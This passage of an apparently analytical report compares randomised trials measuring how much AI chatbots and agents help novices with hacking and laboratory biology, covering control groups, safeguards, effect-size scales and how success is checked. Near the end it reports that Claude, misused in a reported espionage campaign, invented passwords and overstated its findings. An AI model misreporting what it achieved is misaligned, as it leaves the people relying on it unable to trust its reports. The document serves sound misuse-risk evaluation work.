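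They base their suggested study size on how persistent an attacker would be. Someone with a 1% chance of giving up after each failure would make about 100 attempts on average, so even a 1% success rate per attempt would matter. They therefore suggest at least 100 people in the AI group. But at that success rate, a group of 100 would still have a 37% chance of no successes, so a trial with none would not rule out success by very persistent attackers.

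### The UK AI Security Institute's studies

Two findings in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, appear more worrying than the Active Site result. In one, non-experts wrote protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for a virology procedure. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9).

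Like the figure of 4.16 from Zhang and colleagues, this is an odds ratio, not a ratio of success rates. It would mean that 3.4 times as many people wrote a feasible protocol with AI if 10% did so without it, but only 1.6 times as many if 50% did. The report does not give the success rate without AI, so readers cannot tell how large the gain was in practice. It also leaves out the number of participants, the models they used and the time they had.

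The other finding comes from AISI's own laboratory studies. AISI reports that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a language model, and that those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. In its report, AISI does not describe the tasks or say how many people took part, how many succeeded or whether there was a control group. It said it aimed to publish more of these results. Hong and colleagues cite the report as an example of laboratory studies that were small, short or both.

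AISI's laboratory finding is compatible with the Active Site trial. In that trial, 53 of 77 novices with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 42 of 76 without it. Four people with AI completed all three core tasks, as did five without it. A report on the AI group alone could still have truthfully stated that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. AISI presents its finding as evidence that the models' skill at solving laboratory problems gives people real help, but without a comparison group, the finding shows only that AI did not prevent them from succeeding.

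The protocol study had a comparison group, and its result fits the large gains that Zhang and colleagues found on written biology tasks. It is also consistent with the Active Site result, because a person can write a feasible protocol and still fail to carry it out.

AISI found that heavy users did better, while Hong and colleagues found no clear relationship. These findings may not conflict, because the Active Site interval is wide enough to include a substantial advantage and the two measures of use may differ. People whose experiments keep going have more to ask about, so a count of all their messages could rise with success even if the answers were useless. Hong and colleagues used the average per session, which partly avoids this problem. Readers cannot tell whether the results differ unless AISI publishes its measure and its numbers.

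### Newer models and automated laboratories

By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. In November, Rodriguez and colleagues still described such a trial as something for the future. The median prediction in a survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, was that only 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat.

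Staff time is a bigger obstacle than money to running a laboratory trial. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which METR compares with an estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a set of written biology questions. But the trial needed four people's full attention for more than a year. Much of that work went into designing and piloting tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting participants, and a repeat could reuse some of it.

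METR also suggests a continuous trial, which would recruit new participants as developers release new models. Such a trial would need new control participants throughout. If it compared people using a 2027 model with a control group from 2025, any difference might come from better videos or a different mix of recruits.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of how well AI agents interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks, including ambiguous images and failed experiments. Novices in the Active Site trial often had to make similar judgements, so an agent that makes them well could be more useful in a laboratory than one that only answers questions. This could affect the results of a new trial, but the test has no human participants and cannot measure how much AI helps novices.

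In the other development, AI agents could take over some laboratory work from people. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where agents turn ordinary written requests into molecular biology experiments and run the equipment. This is closer to what happened in hacking, where agents went from advising novices to doing the task for them. People still built and configured the laboratory, prepared and replenished its materials, and dealt with some equipment failures. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells.

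As Turner points out, the person who requests an experiment may need little expertise, but the system still depends on other people's expertise. With access to such a laboratory, a novice might need much less manual skill than the Active Site participants did, but better agents would not help novices who couldn't get access. A trial of automated laboratories would therefore have to measure how easily novices could get access to one, as well as what they could do with it.

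## Participants, control groups and model access

Two trials can report very different uplift even if AI helps people equally in both. Suppose 20% of novices complete a task without AI and 40% complete it when they use AI freely. In a strict trial, everyone in the AI group uses it and nobody in the control group does, so the measured uplift is 20 points. In a looser trial, 40% of the AI group get no benefit because they hardly use the AI or it refuses their requests, and 15% of the control group secretly use it and benefit fully. The success rates are then 32% in the AI group and 23% in the control group, so the measured uplift is 9 points.

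Real trials differ in these ways and several others. The table compares five that included novices. Two were cyber trials, one by Aguirre and colleagues at RAND and the other by Meta. The third, by Zhang and colleagues, was a written biology study in two parts. The last two were laboratory trials, one by Hong and colleagues at Active Site and the other by Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos. Dashes mark missing information.

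| | RAND, cyber | Meta, cyber | Short biology questions | Long biology tasks | Active Site, laboratory | Los Alamos, laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 157 novices and more technical people | 62 employees, half of them security experts | 10 people, mostly non-scientists | 47 people from science or engineering | 153 people, mostly undergraduates | 10 employees new to laboratory biology |
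| Control condition | No AI | Search engine only, same people | Internet without AI, same people | Internet without AI | Internet without AI | Internet without AI |
| Time | 8 hours | 1 hour with AI, 1 without | 1.5 to 6 hours per question | 5 or 13 hours | 39 four-hour sessions | About 3 days, two attempts |
| Training in AI use | — | — | Some had experience | Some had experience | 4 hours for both groups | Experts could help with questions to the AI |
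| Models | o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3 405B | Several, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Several, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models of mid-2025 | o1 |
| Safeguards | On | Off | On | On | Safety classifiers off | — |
| Incentives | — | — | Mostly hourly pay, no performance bonus | — | Hourly pay and a completion bonus | — |
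| Outcome | Attack chains completed | Attack phases completed | Answers that match a key | Scores for code and designs | Measured laboratory results | Stages completed, product detected |

Much of the published advice on these choices comes from Paskov and colleagues, who interviewed 16 researchers in July and August 2025, just before RAND's cyber trial began. The interviewees discussed 16 studies, including six on biology and seven on possible misuse. Sample sizes ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the interviews provide little information about how developers run their own trials.

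### Who counts as a novice

RAND's novices were the less technical of its two groups. Zhang and colleagues gave their long biology tasks to people who could already program, so AI had to supply only the biology on the coding tasks. This may partly explain why AI added 61 points on one such task. The closest equivalent in cyber would be a trial with professional programmers who had never studied security.

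Choosing less experienced people lowers the control group's success rate, but it could raise or lower measured uplift. People who know less have more to gain on a moderately difficult task, but a floor effect hides any gain on a very hard one, such as RAND's harder attack chains.

People new to a field can also be unusually able. Active Site's participants averaged about 115 on a test of non-verbal reasoning, which is higher than roughly five in six people score. Participants with higher scores were more likely to succeed at cell culture, so both groups probably did better than typical beginners would have.

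### Stand-ins for malicious actors

Nobody can recruit real would-be attackers for a trial, so researchers use students, employees or paid volunteers. Active Site's participants had to be free for four hours a day, five days a week, and attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average. They were paid by the hour to work towards goals that somebody else had chosen. A real attacker could take longer, pick an easier route or pay for help, but might also have to work in secret and without a stocked laboratory. These differences affect success both with and without AI, so it is unclear whether trials with stand-ins overstate or understate uplift.

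An average can also hide AI's effect on the people who matter most. Paskov and colleagues point out that policy decisions often depend on rare or hostile behaviour. Suppose AI raises the chance of success from zero to 50% for the 2 most determined people in every 100 and does nothing for the rest. The average uplift would be 1 percentage point, and a trial would need about 800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Recruiting only very persistent people would be a cheaper way to find such an effect, but the result would not apply to novices in general.

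### Control groups when search includes AI

An internet-only control group was easy to define when chatbots and search engines were separate products. Search engines now often show an AI-written summary above the results, so researchers have to remove a feature most people use. Active Site blocked AI tools, including search summaries, on the devices it supplied and on the network. Zhang and colleagues told control participants to use a type of search that omits the summaries.

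Comparing a new model's users with a control group that has no AI shows how much AI helps in total, while comparing them with a group that has ordinary search, including AI summaries, shows how much the model adds to what people already have. Uplift will usually look smaller in the second comparison, even if the model is just as helpful. A developer deciding whether to release a model may care more about what it adds to existing tools, while a government assessing how much the danger has grown needs to know the total effect of AI.

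One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues used the term "boiling frog" for the risk of measuring only what each new model adds to the last. If 10% of novices succeed without AI, and 20%, 30% and 40% succeed with three successive models, each model adds only 10 percentage points, but novices with the third model are four times as likely to succeed as those without AI. A trial could measure both the latest model's added effect and the total effect of AI by using three groups: one with no AI, one with widely available AI and one with the new model. It would need about 50% more participants than a trial with two groups.

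### Secret use of AI

An interviewee said cheating is a bigger worry in uplift studies than in drug trials, because people in a drug trial's control group usually can't get the drug, while anyone can open a chatbot. If control participants who secretly use AI benefit as much as the AI group, the measured uplift shrinks in proportion to their share of the control group. If a quarter of the control group cheated, a true uplift of 20 points would look like 15, and the trial would need nearly 1.8 times as many people to detect it.

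Control participants' use of AI probably had little effect on Active Site's results. The four who admitted using it did so in no more than a quarter of their sessions. Even if they had gained its full benefit, correcting for them would add less than one point to the 14-point difference in cell culture. Others may have used AI without admitting it, but the blocks on devices and networks make widespread cheating unlikely.

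Zhang and colleagues relied more on trust. They argue that most participants in the written tasks had little reason to cheat, because they were staff paid by the hour with no performance bonus. That is reasonable, but it points to a trade-off that Paskov and colleagues also note. Rewards make people try as hard as a real attacker might, but also make secret AI use more tempting.

Uplift shrinks in the same way when people in the AI group don't use the AI. In Active Site's trial, use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens per person. The trial compared participants by assigned group, so it measured the effect of having access to AI, which may be smaller than the effect of using it. An attacker who had chosen to rely on AI would presumably use it.

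### Skill at using AI

Participants' skill at using AI can change a result as much as the choice of model. One interviewee expected someone who had never used a chatbot to show little uplift, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants already had such practice, which probably gave them more uplift than ordinary novices would get.

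Active Site tried to even out the differences with its four-hour course on writing prompts, using image and document tools, and dealing with false answers. The course included no examples from the laboratory tasks. If only the AI group had taken it, nobody could have separated the effect of the AI from that of the course.

It is unclear how much AI experience mattered. In Active Site's AI group, people whose self-reported AI experience was one standard deviation higher had 0.78 times the odds of success at cell culture. The 95% interval runs from 0.46 to 1.31, so the data are compatible with experience having helped moderately or having hindered. People may also misjudge their own skill.

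An interviewee complained that researchers often confuse how much people gain from a model today with how much they would gain after several years of learning to use it. Untrained novices are suitable for measuring today's gain. A developer about to release a model that people will use for years should care more about the later gain, and would learn more from participants with plenty of practice.

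### Models that change during a trial

Developers can update a model without telling its users. Paskov and colleagues rate this as the only problem on their list with little or no precedent in other kinds of trial. A researcher planning a cyber study told them that a model had begun refusing many more requests, though its name hadn't changed. More refusals would lower the measured uplift, and an update that made the model more capable would raise it.

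Active Site chose to add new models as developers released them. GPT-5 arrived six weeks into the eight-week trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. The comparison between groups stayed fair because everyone in the AI group got the new models at the same time, but the result reflects a changing set of models. GPT-5 can't have caused the AI group's early lead in cell culture, since half the group had already succeeded by day 31.

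Even when sessions are short, participants who take part on different dates may use different versions of a model. Each person in RAND's trial had only eight hours, but the trial ran from September to January. Unless RAND fixed the versions, participants in January may have used a different model from those in September, even if the name was the same.

### Knowing who has AI

Participants know whether they have been given AI, because a chatbot has no convincing placebo. Those with AI may try harder because they expect to succeed, or less hard because they expect the AI to do the work. Those without it may feel unfairly treated and give up, so the direction of the bias is unknown. In the Active Site study, the same number of people attended regularly in both groups, so there is no sign that the control group lost interest and left.

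Whether these expectations count as a bias depends on the purpose of the trial. If a would-be attacker persists only because they believe AI will help, that persistence is part of the danger, so Aguirre and colleagues include motivation in what they call onboarding uplift. But expectations are a bias if the trial is meant to measure how good a model's advice is. In that case, researchers could give both groups AI and conceal which group has the better model, although this would measure only the difference between the models.

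### Safeguards

Half of the AI users in RAND's trial met refusals. For 40% of those people, or about one AI user in five, the interruption lasted at least three further messages. Aguirre and colleagues report that refusals made participants less efficient, but it is hard to tell how much they reduced uplift. Comparing people who met refusals with people who didn't would be misleading, because people who got further into an attack may have made more sensitive requests.

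On the easiest attack chain, AI added 18 points for novices. If half the novices met refusals and lost all the benefit of AI, the same models without safeguards would have added about 36 points, which is a rough upper limit. The real loss was probably much smaller, since many of the novices who met refusals must have received useful answers to other questions.

Active Site turned off the models' safety classifiers, or filters. The models could still refuse requests because of their training, but the harmless tasks gave them little reason to. A practice cyberattack looks much like a real one, so safeguards are likely to affect cyber trials more than laboratory trials with harmless stand-in tasks. Someone who asked a public model for help with a dangerous pathogen would probably meet refusals that Active Site's participants did not.

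The most quoted figure on safeguards comes from Zhang and colleagues, who write in their abstract that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information. In the main text, they make the weaker claim that 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty. They used AI models to classify what participants had written. Their questions after each task covered unhelpful and frustrating answers but did not mention refusals, so anyone who met a refusal and didn't write about it would have counted towards the 89.6%.

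The figure also can't be a simple percentage of participants. The same analysis gives 83.1% as the share who tried to verify the AI's answers, and no whole number of people out of 57 or fewer produces that percentage. The two figures match 69 and 64 out of 77, so the analysis probably counted some of the study's 57 participants more than once. The first figure is still fair evidence that safeguards seldom interfered with these written tasks in 2025. It doesn't conflict with RAND's finding, because RAND counted everyone who met a refusal, including people for whom it made little difference.

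Trials without safeguards help researchers judge the worst case, such as misuse of an open-weight model, while trials with safeguards show what customers of a commercial service can do. To measure how much protection safeguards provide, researchers could randomly assign AI users to the same model with or without them. OpenAI's 2024 study came close, but its experts and students had different safeguards, so the effect of safeguards can't be separated from that of expertise.

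### Why the estimates answer different questions

RAND measured how much commercial chatbots with safeguards helped less skilled people attack practice systems in one working day. Active Site studied able beginners who had brief training, a stocked laboratory and eight weeks, and measured how much models with fewer restrictions helped them compared with using the internet without AI. The Los Alamos trial measured what novices could do with an expert nearby.

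Subtracting one trial's estimate from another's therefore doesn't isolate the difference between hacking and biology. AI added 18 points on RAND's easiest chain, while the AI group did 1 point worse on Active Site's core tasks, but the trials also differed in almost every row of the table. Some of the known biases don't help explain the gap. Safeguards probably held back RAND's participants more than Active Site's, so giving RAND's participants unrestricted models would be more likely to widen the gap than close it.

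### Which remedies would make the fields comparable

Researchers could fairly easily agree on rules for control groups, which would remove a difference between studies that has nothing to do with hacking or biology. The rules would cover which search tools participants may use, whether they may ask for help and how researchers check that they comply. Paskov and colleagues heard several practical suggestions, including restricted laptops, separate rooms and an amnesty after the trial for participants who admit to using AI. Studies in both fields could also easily use the same course and short test of AI skill.

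Fixed model versions would help just as much but need the developers' cooperation. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends them. The safeguards and any connected tools must be fixed too, because a change to either can alter the result. The main drawback is that the model may be out of date by the time the researchers publish. This matters less for comparing fields, because a one-day cyber trial and an eight-week laboratory trial would have used the same model.

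A shared task library would let several organisations split the cost of designing and testing tasks, and it would make cyber trials easier to compare with each other. It would help less with comparisons between fields, because breaking into a server is not equivalent to growing cells. For those comparisons, it would be useful mainly if it recorded how many novices complete each task without AI in a given time, so that researchers could choose tasks of similar difficulty.

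Task libraries also become outdated at different speeds. Sperisen and colleagues found that RAND's hacking challenges became too easy for agents within months. Published solutions can also spoil written questions. Laboratory tasks should last longer, because somebody who knows the correct method still has to carry it out.

Other proposals would help little here. Paskov and colleagues suggest studying gradual product releases, where some customers get access before others, but very few customers attempt the tasks that matter for misuse. Statistical adjustment can correct for some differences between participants, but only if both trials recorded those differences in the same way.

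Testing the same people in both fields would be the most convincing approach. Researchers could recruit people new to both hacking and biology, give a random half AI, and have everyone attempt a hacking task, a written biology task and a short laboratory task in random order. The model, safeguards and control rules would stay the same throughout. If AI then helped more with hacking than with laboratory work, the difference would have to come from the tasks, including how hard they are without AI. The trial might need up to twice as many people as a trial in one field for the same precision, because the difference between two uplifts includes the uncertainty in both.

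## Effect sizes on a common scale

Even trials with identical participants and rules can look different if they report their results on different scales. Three of the most quoted uplift figures use three different measures. RAND's 18 points for novices on its easiest attack chain is a difference between success rates, Active Site's 1.4-fold gain on a typical laboratory task is a ratio of success rates, and the 4.16 times reported for written biology is a ratio of odds. Nobody can rank these figures as they stand.

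Converting these effects to a common scale changes their ranking. The 4.16 corresponds to a gain of about 13 percentage points, which is smaller than RAND's 18. As a ratio of success rates, it is about 3.5, which is larger than RAND's ratio unless fewer than about 7% of RAND's novices finished without AI. The 1.4-fold gain would be 3 percentage points on a task that 6.6% of people complete without AI, or 23 points on one that 55% complete without it.

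### Converting between measures

In the cell culture task run by Hong and colleagues, 53 of 77 people succeeded with AI (68.8%) and 42 of 76 without it (55.3%). There are several correct ways to describe this:

- The difference is 13.6 percentage points.
- The risk ratio is 68.8 divided by 55.3, or 1.25.
- The odds of success were 53 to 24 with AI (2.21) and 42 to 34 without it (1.24), so the odds ratio is about 1.8.
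- The failure rate fell from 44.7% to 31.2%, so there were 30% fewer failures.

The same conversion is possible wherever both success rates are public:

| Outcome | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site, cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.6 points | 1.25 | 1.8 |
| Active Site, production task | 11.8% | 18.2% | 6.3 points | 1.5 | 1.7 |
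| Active Site, all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Los Alamos, finished on first attempt | 20% | 60% | 40 points | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Written biology, correct answers | about 5% | over 17% | about 13 points | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Penetration test, reached internal machines | 15% | 65% | 50 points | 4.3 | 10.5 |
| NeuroGrid, team solved a challenge | 46.0% | 72.5% | 26.5 points | 1.6 | 3.1 |

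In the Active Site trial, AI's apparent benefit was twice as large for the cell culture task as for the production task when measured in percentage points, but smaller when measured as a risk ratio. The odds ratios for the two tasks were nearly the same.

Some of these figures are much less reliable than others. The Los Alamos pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues had five people in each group, so one more success in the control group would have halved the ratio from 3.0 to 1.5. The NeuroGrid comparison includes many teams, but that doesn't make it reliable, because the teams chose whether to use AI. Hack The Box also gives the AI teams' rate as 73.3%, but its count of 87 out of 120 is 72.5%.

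Several studies can't be converted to a common scale because the necessary figures weren't published. RAND's summary of its cyber trial gives the gain on the easiest chain but not the success rates behind it. The UK AI Security Institute published an odds ratio of 4.7 for virology protocols without the two success rates it compares, and Meta gave no figures for its chemical and biological scenarios.

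Che and colleagues counted steps rather than successes, but their common-language effect size can be compared with differences in pass rates. It is the chance that a random person with AI does better than a random person without it. For a pass-or-fail task, that chance is 50% plus half the percentage-point difference in pass rates, if ties count as half. RAND's 18-point difference therefore converts to 0.59, the same as Che and colleagues' estimate, and the cell culture result converts to 0.57. The match between the two cyber studies is partly luck, since Che and colleagues' interval of 0.46 to 0.72 corresponds to anything from −8 to +44 points.

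### Why the starting rate matters

If AI doubles the success rate (a ratio of 2), 10 more people in every 1,000 succeed when the rate without AI is 1%, and 400 more when it is 40%.

A high starting rate also limits how large the risk ratio can be. In cell culture, 55% succeeded without AI, so an AI that got everyone through would have had a risk ratio of only 1.8. On a task with a starting rate of 5%, the ratio could reach 20. This is one reason why the largest ratios come from tasks that almost nobody can do unaided. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters about a future laboratory trial that finds a fivefold uplift, which is possible only if at most 20% succeed without AI. At Active Site's starting rate of 6.6%, a fivefold uplift would mean that a third of the AI group finished.

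For the same reason, Active Site's 1.4-fold estimate can't apply to every task. On the warm-up, which 78% completed without AI, a 1.4-fold increase would mean a success rate of about 110%. Odds ratios avoid this problem, so they are safer for comparing tasks of different difficulty. But they are hard to interpret, and percentage points are better for estimating how many more people would succeed. Researchers who publish the number of successes in each group let readers calculate all three measures.

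The starting rate also depends partly on the researchers' choices. Active Site didn't open its measurement task until session 23 of 39, so the low success rates there may reflect a lack of time as well as difficulty. The effect size also depends on which outcome counts as success. In that task, people with AI reached an easier milestone about twice as often as people without it (18.2% against 9.2%), but the ratio for full success was 1.6. In the DNA task, the AI group did better at the milestone but not at full success. All these intervals are wide, so the differences may be due to chance, but reporting only the milestone could give quite a different impression from reporting only full success.

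### What the Active Site trial could detect

Hong and colleagues planned their trial to have a 90% chance of detecting the effect they expected. In a companion study, subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) predicted lower success rates but a similar ratio.

| Core sequence of three tasks | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
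|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 points | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% | 15.0 points | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The researchers' planning assumptions were wrong mainly for the DNA and production tasks. They had assumed that 58.5% of people would complete the DNA task without AI and 85.5% with it, but the actual figures were 18.4% and 15.6%. They had also expected AI to help most on this task. Their paper describes success at cell culture as much higher than anticipated, yet they had assumed 53% for the control group and observed 55%.

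With so few successes, the trial lost much of its power. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that it had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 for the core sequence. An effect of that size would nearly double the share of people who finished, from the observed starting rate of 6.6% to about 12%. A rough calculation suggests that a trial would need over 300 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting it. For an odds ratio of 3, close to the planned effect, the trial's power was 73%.

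The result contradicts the forecasts when the effect is measured as a difference in percentage points, but not when it is measured as a risk ratio. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to +6.9 points, which excludes the 21.6 points in the plan and the 15 points in the forecast. The interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the planned ratio of 2.1 and the forecast ratio of 2.3. The forecasters clearly overestimated how many people would finish. They may still have been right that AI roughly doubles the chance of finishing, though the data weakly suggest that AI lowers it.

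Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the main result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That conclusion is fair if a large effect means many more people finishing, but much less secure if it means a large ratio. Hong and colleagues point out that forecasters also tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science. Parry and colleagues report that forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after the forecasters saw both the trial's results and each other's predictions, so the results alone may not have persuaded them.

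### What "not significant" allows in RAND's skill tiers

Aguirre and colleagues suggest that novices may have gained more than technical participants (18 points against 5) because of "skill-levelling", in which AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger people. If the tiers were equal in size and about half of the participants finished, each gain has a margin of error of about 22 points. The results would easily fit a true gain of 12 points in both tiers, or a gain of 35 points for novices and none for technical participants. Under the same assumptions, RAND would have needed more than 1,800 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 13-point difference between the two tiers' gains.

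The choice of scale alone could also produce skill-levelling. Suppose AI raises the success rate of novices from 30% to 48% and that of technical participants from 90% to 95%. Those gains are 18 and 5 points, as in the trial, but the odds ratio is about 2.1 in both tiers. The technical participants gain fewer points because they have less room to improve. RAND could show whether this happened by publishing the success rates for each tier.

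### How small gains multiply

A small gain at each step can greatly raise the chance of finishing a task with many steps. In a hypothetical task with ten independent steps, a person who passes each step 80% of the time has a 10.7% chance of passing all ten (0.8^10). If AI raises the success rate at each step by a tenth, from 80% to 88%, the chance of finishing rises to 27.9%, which is 2.6 times as high (1.1^10).

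A trial that tested one step at a time, with 76 people in each group, would detect a rise in the success rate from 80% to 88% only about a quarter of the time.

If the tenth step works only 1% of the time and AI doesn't help with it, AI raises the chance of finishing from 0.13% to 0.32%. The ratio is still 2.4, but the gain is less than a fifth of a percentage point, so for practical purposes the hard step cancels the benefit. If AI instead solved that step and helped with nothing else, the chance would rise to 13.4%. This is a good argument for RAND's recommendation that researchers concentrate on bottlenecks, where a little uplift could lead to many more successful attacks.

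In practice, steps are rarely independent. People who are careful at one step tend to be careful at the next, and an early mistake may cause a later failure. If the same people passed all ten steps, 80% would finish without AI and 88% with it, a gain of only 1.1-fold. The gain on real tasks is probably between 1.1-fold and 2.6-fold.

Active Site's data show this kind of link. The planners had allowed for a moderate correlation between cell culture and production, which raised their estimate for the control group from 13% to 18.8%. Because production required success at cell culture, finishing the core sequence meant completing both the production and DNA tasks. If success at the two had been unrelated, about two people in each group would have completed both, but five did so without AI and four with it. Poor attendance explains little of this, because the pattern is much the same among people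 who came regularly.

The DNA task also shows how one hard step limits how many people complete a whole sequence. Only 15.6% of the AI group completed this task, so even perfect help with the other two could not have raised the group's overall completion rate above 15.6%.

### Which differences between fields survive

The intervals below for the RAND, Los Alamos and penetration-testing results, and the interval in points for written biology, are rough calculations from published figures. The RAND figures for novices also depend on the assumptions above about the tiers' size and success rate.

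| Kind of outcome | Study | Difference (95% interval) | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest attack chain, novices with chatbots | Aguirre and colleagues | +18 points (−4 to +40) | Unknown |
| Harder attack chains, chatbots | Aguirre and colleagues | At most about +4 points | Unknown |
| Progress through cyber tasks, AI-written code | Che and colleagues | +0.88 steps (0.16 to 1.71) | Not applicable |
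| Reaching internal machines, coding agent | Yu and colleagues | +50 points (+20 to +70) | 4.3 (1.5 to 13) |
| Biology questions with known answers | Zhang and colleagues | +13 points (+7 to +22) | 3.5 (2.4 to 5.3) |
| Feasible virology protocols | UK AI Security Institute | Unknown | Unknown; odds ratio 4.7 (2.8 to 7.9) |
| Graded attack plans, 2023 chatbots | Mouton and colleagues | −0.2 on a nine-point scale (−1.2 to +0.8) | Not applicable |
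| Cell culture | Hong and colleagues | +14 points (−2 to +28) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Typical laboratory task, pooled estimate | Hong and colleagues | Not given | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |
| Three core laboratory tasks | Hong and colleagues | −1 point (−10 to +7) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Laboratory pilot, first attempt | Romero-Severson and colleagues | +40 points (−16 to +73) | 3.0 (0.5 to 20) |

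A statistically significant effect in one field and a nonsignificant effect in another do not prove that the fields differ, because the confidence interval for the difference is wider than the interval for either effect.

The trials show no clear difference between how much 2025 chatbots helped novices with hacking and how much they helped with laboratory work. AI added 18 points on RAND's easiest attack chain and 14 points in cell culture. The 4-point gap has a margin of error of about 27 points either way. Too few people succeeded on the harder attack chains and the full laboratory sequence for the trials to show a difference there.

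The contrast between written biology and the full laboratory sequence is stronger. Success rates without AI were similar, about 5% on the written questions and 6.6% in the laboratory, so the choice of measure matters less. With AI, success rose to over 17% on the written questions and fell slightly in the laboratory, a gap larger than chance would easily explain on any of the three measures. However, the written task was to answer one question, while the laboratory task was to complete a three-part project. If we compare written biology with cell culture instead, the gains in percentage points are nearly equal (13 against 14), and the gap in odds ratios (4.2 against 1.8) is only just larger than chance would easily explain. Most of the written answers also came from only ten people.

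The largest difference is between chatbots and agents. Nearly everyone with a chatbot failed RAND's harder challenges, while the agents tested by Sperisen and colleagues solved them all. Sampling error can't explain that difference, though it is unknown how many novices could get the same result as the agents' testers. The 50-point gain in penetration testing also exceeds the gain in cell culture by more than chance would easily explain, but the penetration testers had experience and used a coding agent, while the laboratory novices had chatbots. Until someone runs a laboratory trial with agents, that gap can't be attributed to the difference between hacking and biology.

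## How success is checked in each domain

RAND's agents could solve the hacking challenges through repeated attempts partly because they got almost instant feedback. If that explains their success, the finding may not carry over to biology, where results take longer. But checkability, meaning how quickly, cheaply and clearly someone can tell whether an attempt worked, varies a lot within each field and depends on who is checking.

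### Who needs to know

The user needs to know whether an attempt worked to correct mistakes. The AI needs this feedback to try something else, and its developer needs it to train the AI to do better. The evaluator needs it to score the study. An attempt may be easy for one of them to check and impossible for another.

Software can mark a multiple-choice biology question instantly, but the novices Zhang and colleagues tested did not have the answers while they worked, and the researchers who ran the sessions did not have them for most questions either.

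| Attempt | Delay | Cost of checking | Clarity | What someone learns from a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag challenge | Seconds | Almost nothing | Very clear to everyone | Often an error message, and a solution certainly exists |
| Real intrusion | Seconds for one command, perhaps weeks for the whole attack | Little money, but a risk of detection | Mixed, because defenders may hide what they know | The target may be secure, or the attacker may have missed something |
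| Question with a known answer | Seconds for the evaluator | Little, once experts have written the key | Clear to the evaluator only | Nothing, if the user never sees the mark |
| Graded plan | However long experts need to read it | Expert time | Experts may disagree | Whatever errors the graders notice and report |
| Laboratory task | Days or weeks of work, then a measurement | Staff, materials and instruments | Clear, if there is a set threshold | Often only that something went wrong |

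*AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026), a study of a hacking competition in which people used language models, points out that even a flag cannot show on its own whether a success came from the model or from the person steering it. A trial with a control group can estimate how much AI helped on average, but it can't explain any one success.

### Exercises and real intrusions

People attempting a capture-the-flag challenge know there is a way in, and software confirms when they have found it. People attacking a real network have neither advantage. In the penetration-testing trial by Yu and colleagues, two participants' agents reported having no promising attacks left, and neither participant could tell from this whether the network was secure or the agent had overlooked something. One asked for a broader search, and the agent went on to reach internal machines. The other accepted the agent's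 assessment and stopped.

Apparent successes were unreliable too. Experts examined 411 claimed findings from people with AI and 139 from people without it. They rejected about 105 claims (25.5%) from the AI group, and the published averages imply that they rejected about 27 (19%) from the other group. The rejection rates are fairly close, but the experts had to reject nearly four times as many claims from the AI group because it made so many more.

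Some of the rejected claims repeated other findings, and others were wrong. One report presented a suspected weakness as an account takeover that had not happened. Another named the wrong machine. Reviewers often had to piece together the evidence for a single claim from several of the AI group's 2,250 files and logs.

Attackers also have to deal with false claims from AI. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group, which the company believes was backed by the Chinese state, used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and got into a few. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret. In its full report, Anthropic adds that Claude "frequently overstated findings", so the attackers had to check everything it claimed to have achieved.

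A false claim that a password works is easier to detect than a false claim that a document is secret. Anyone can test a password by trying it, but recognising that a supposedly secret document is already public takes some knowledge of the subject. A novice running the same attack might have noticed the bad passwords without realising that the documents were public.

Defenders make success less likely and harder to recognise. They may watch intruders without reacting, or plant false information for them to find. Most tests leave defenders out. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* notes that the simulated networks had no active defenders and that the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. AISI's later network, Zero Energy, also had no security team.

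In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an AI attacker's success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 55% when the researchers added an AI defender. Such a wide range means the score depends heavily on the defender and the setting as well as on the attacker. Scoring hacking would therefore be less simple with the more realistic tests that Sperisen and colleagues recommend.

### What novices can learn from a failure

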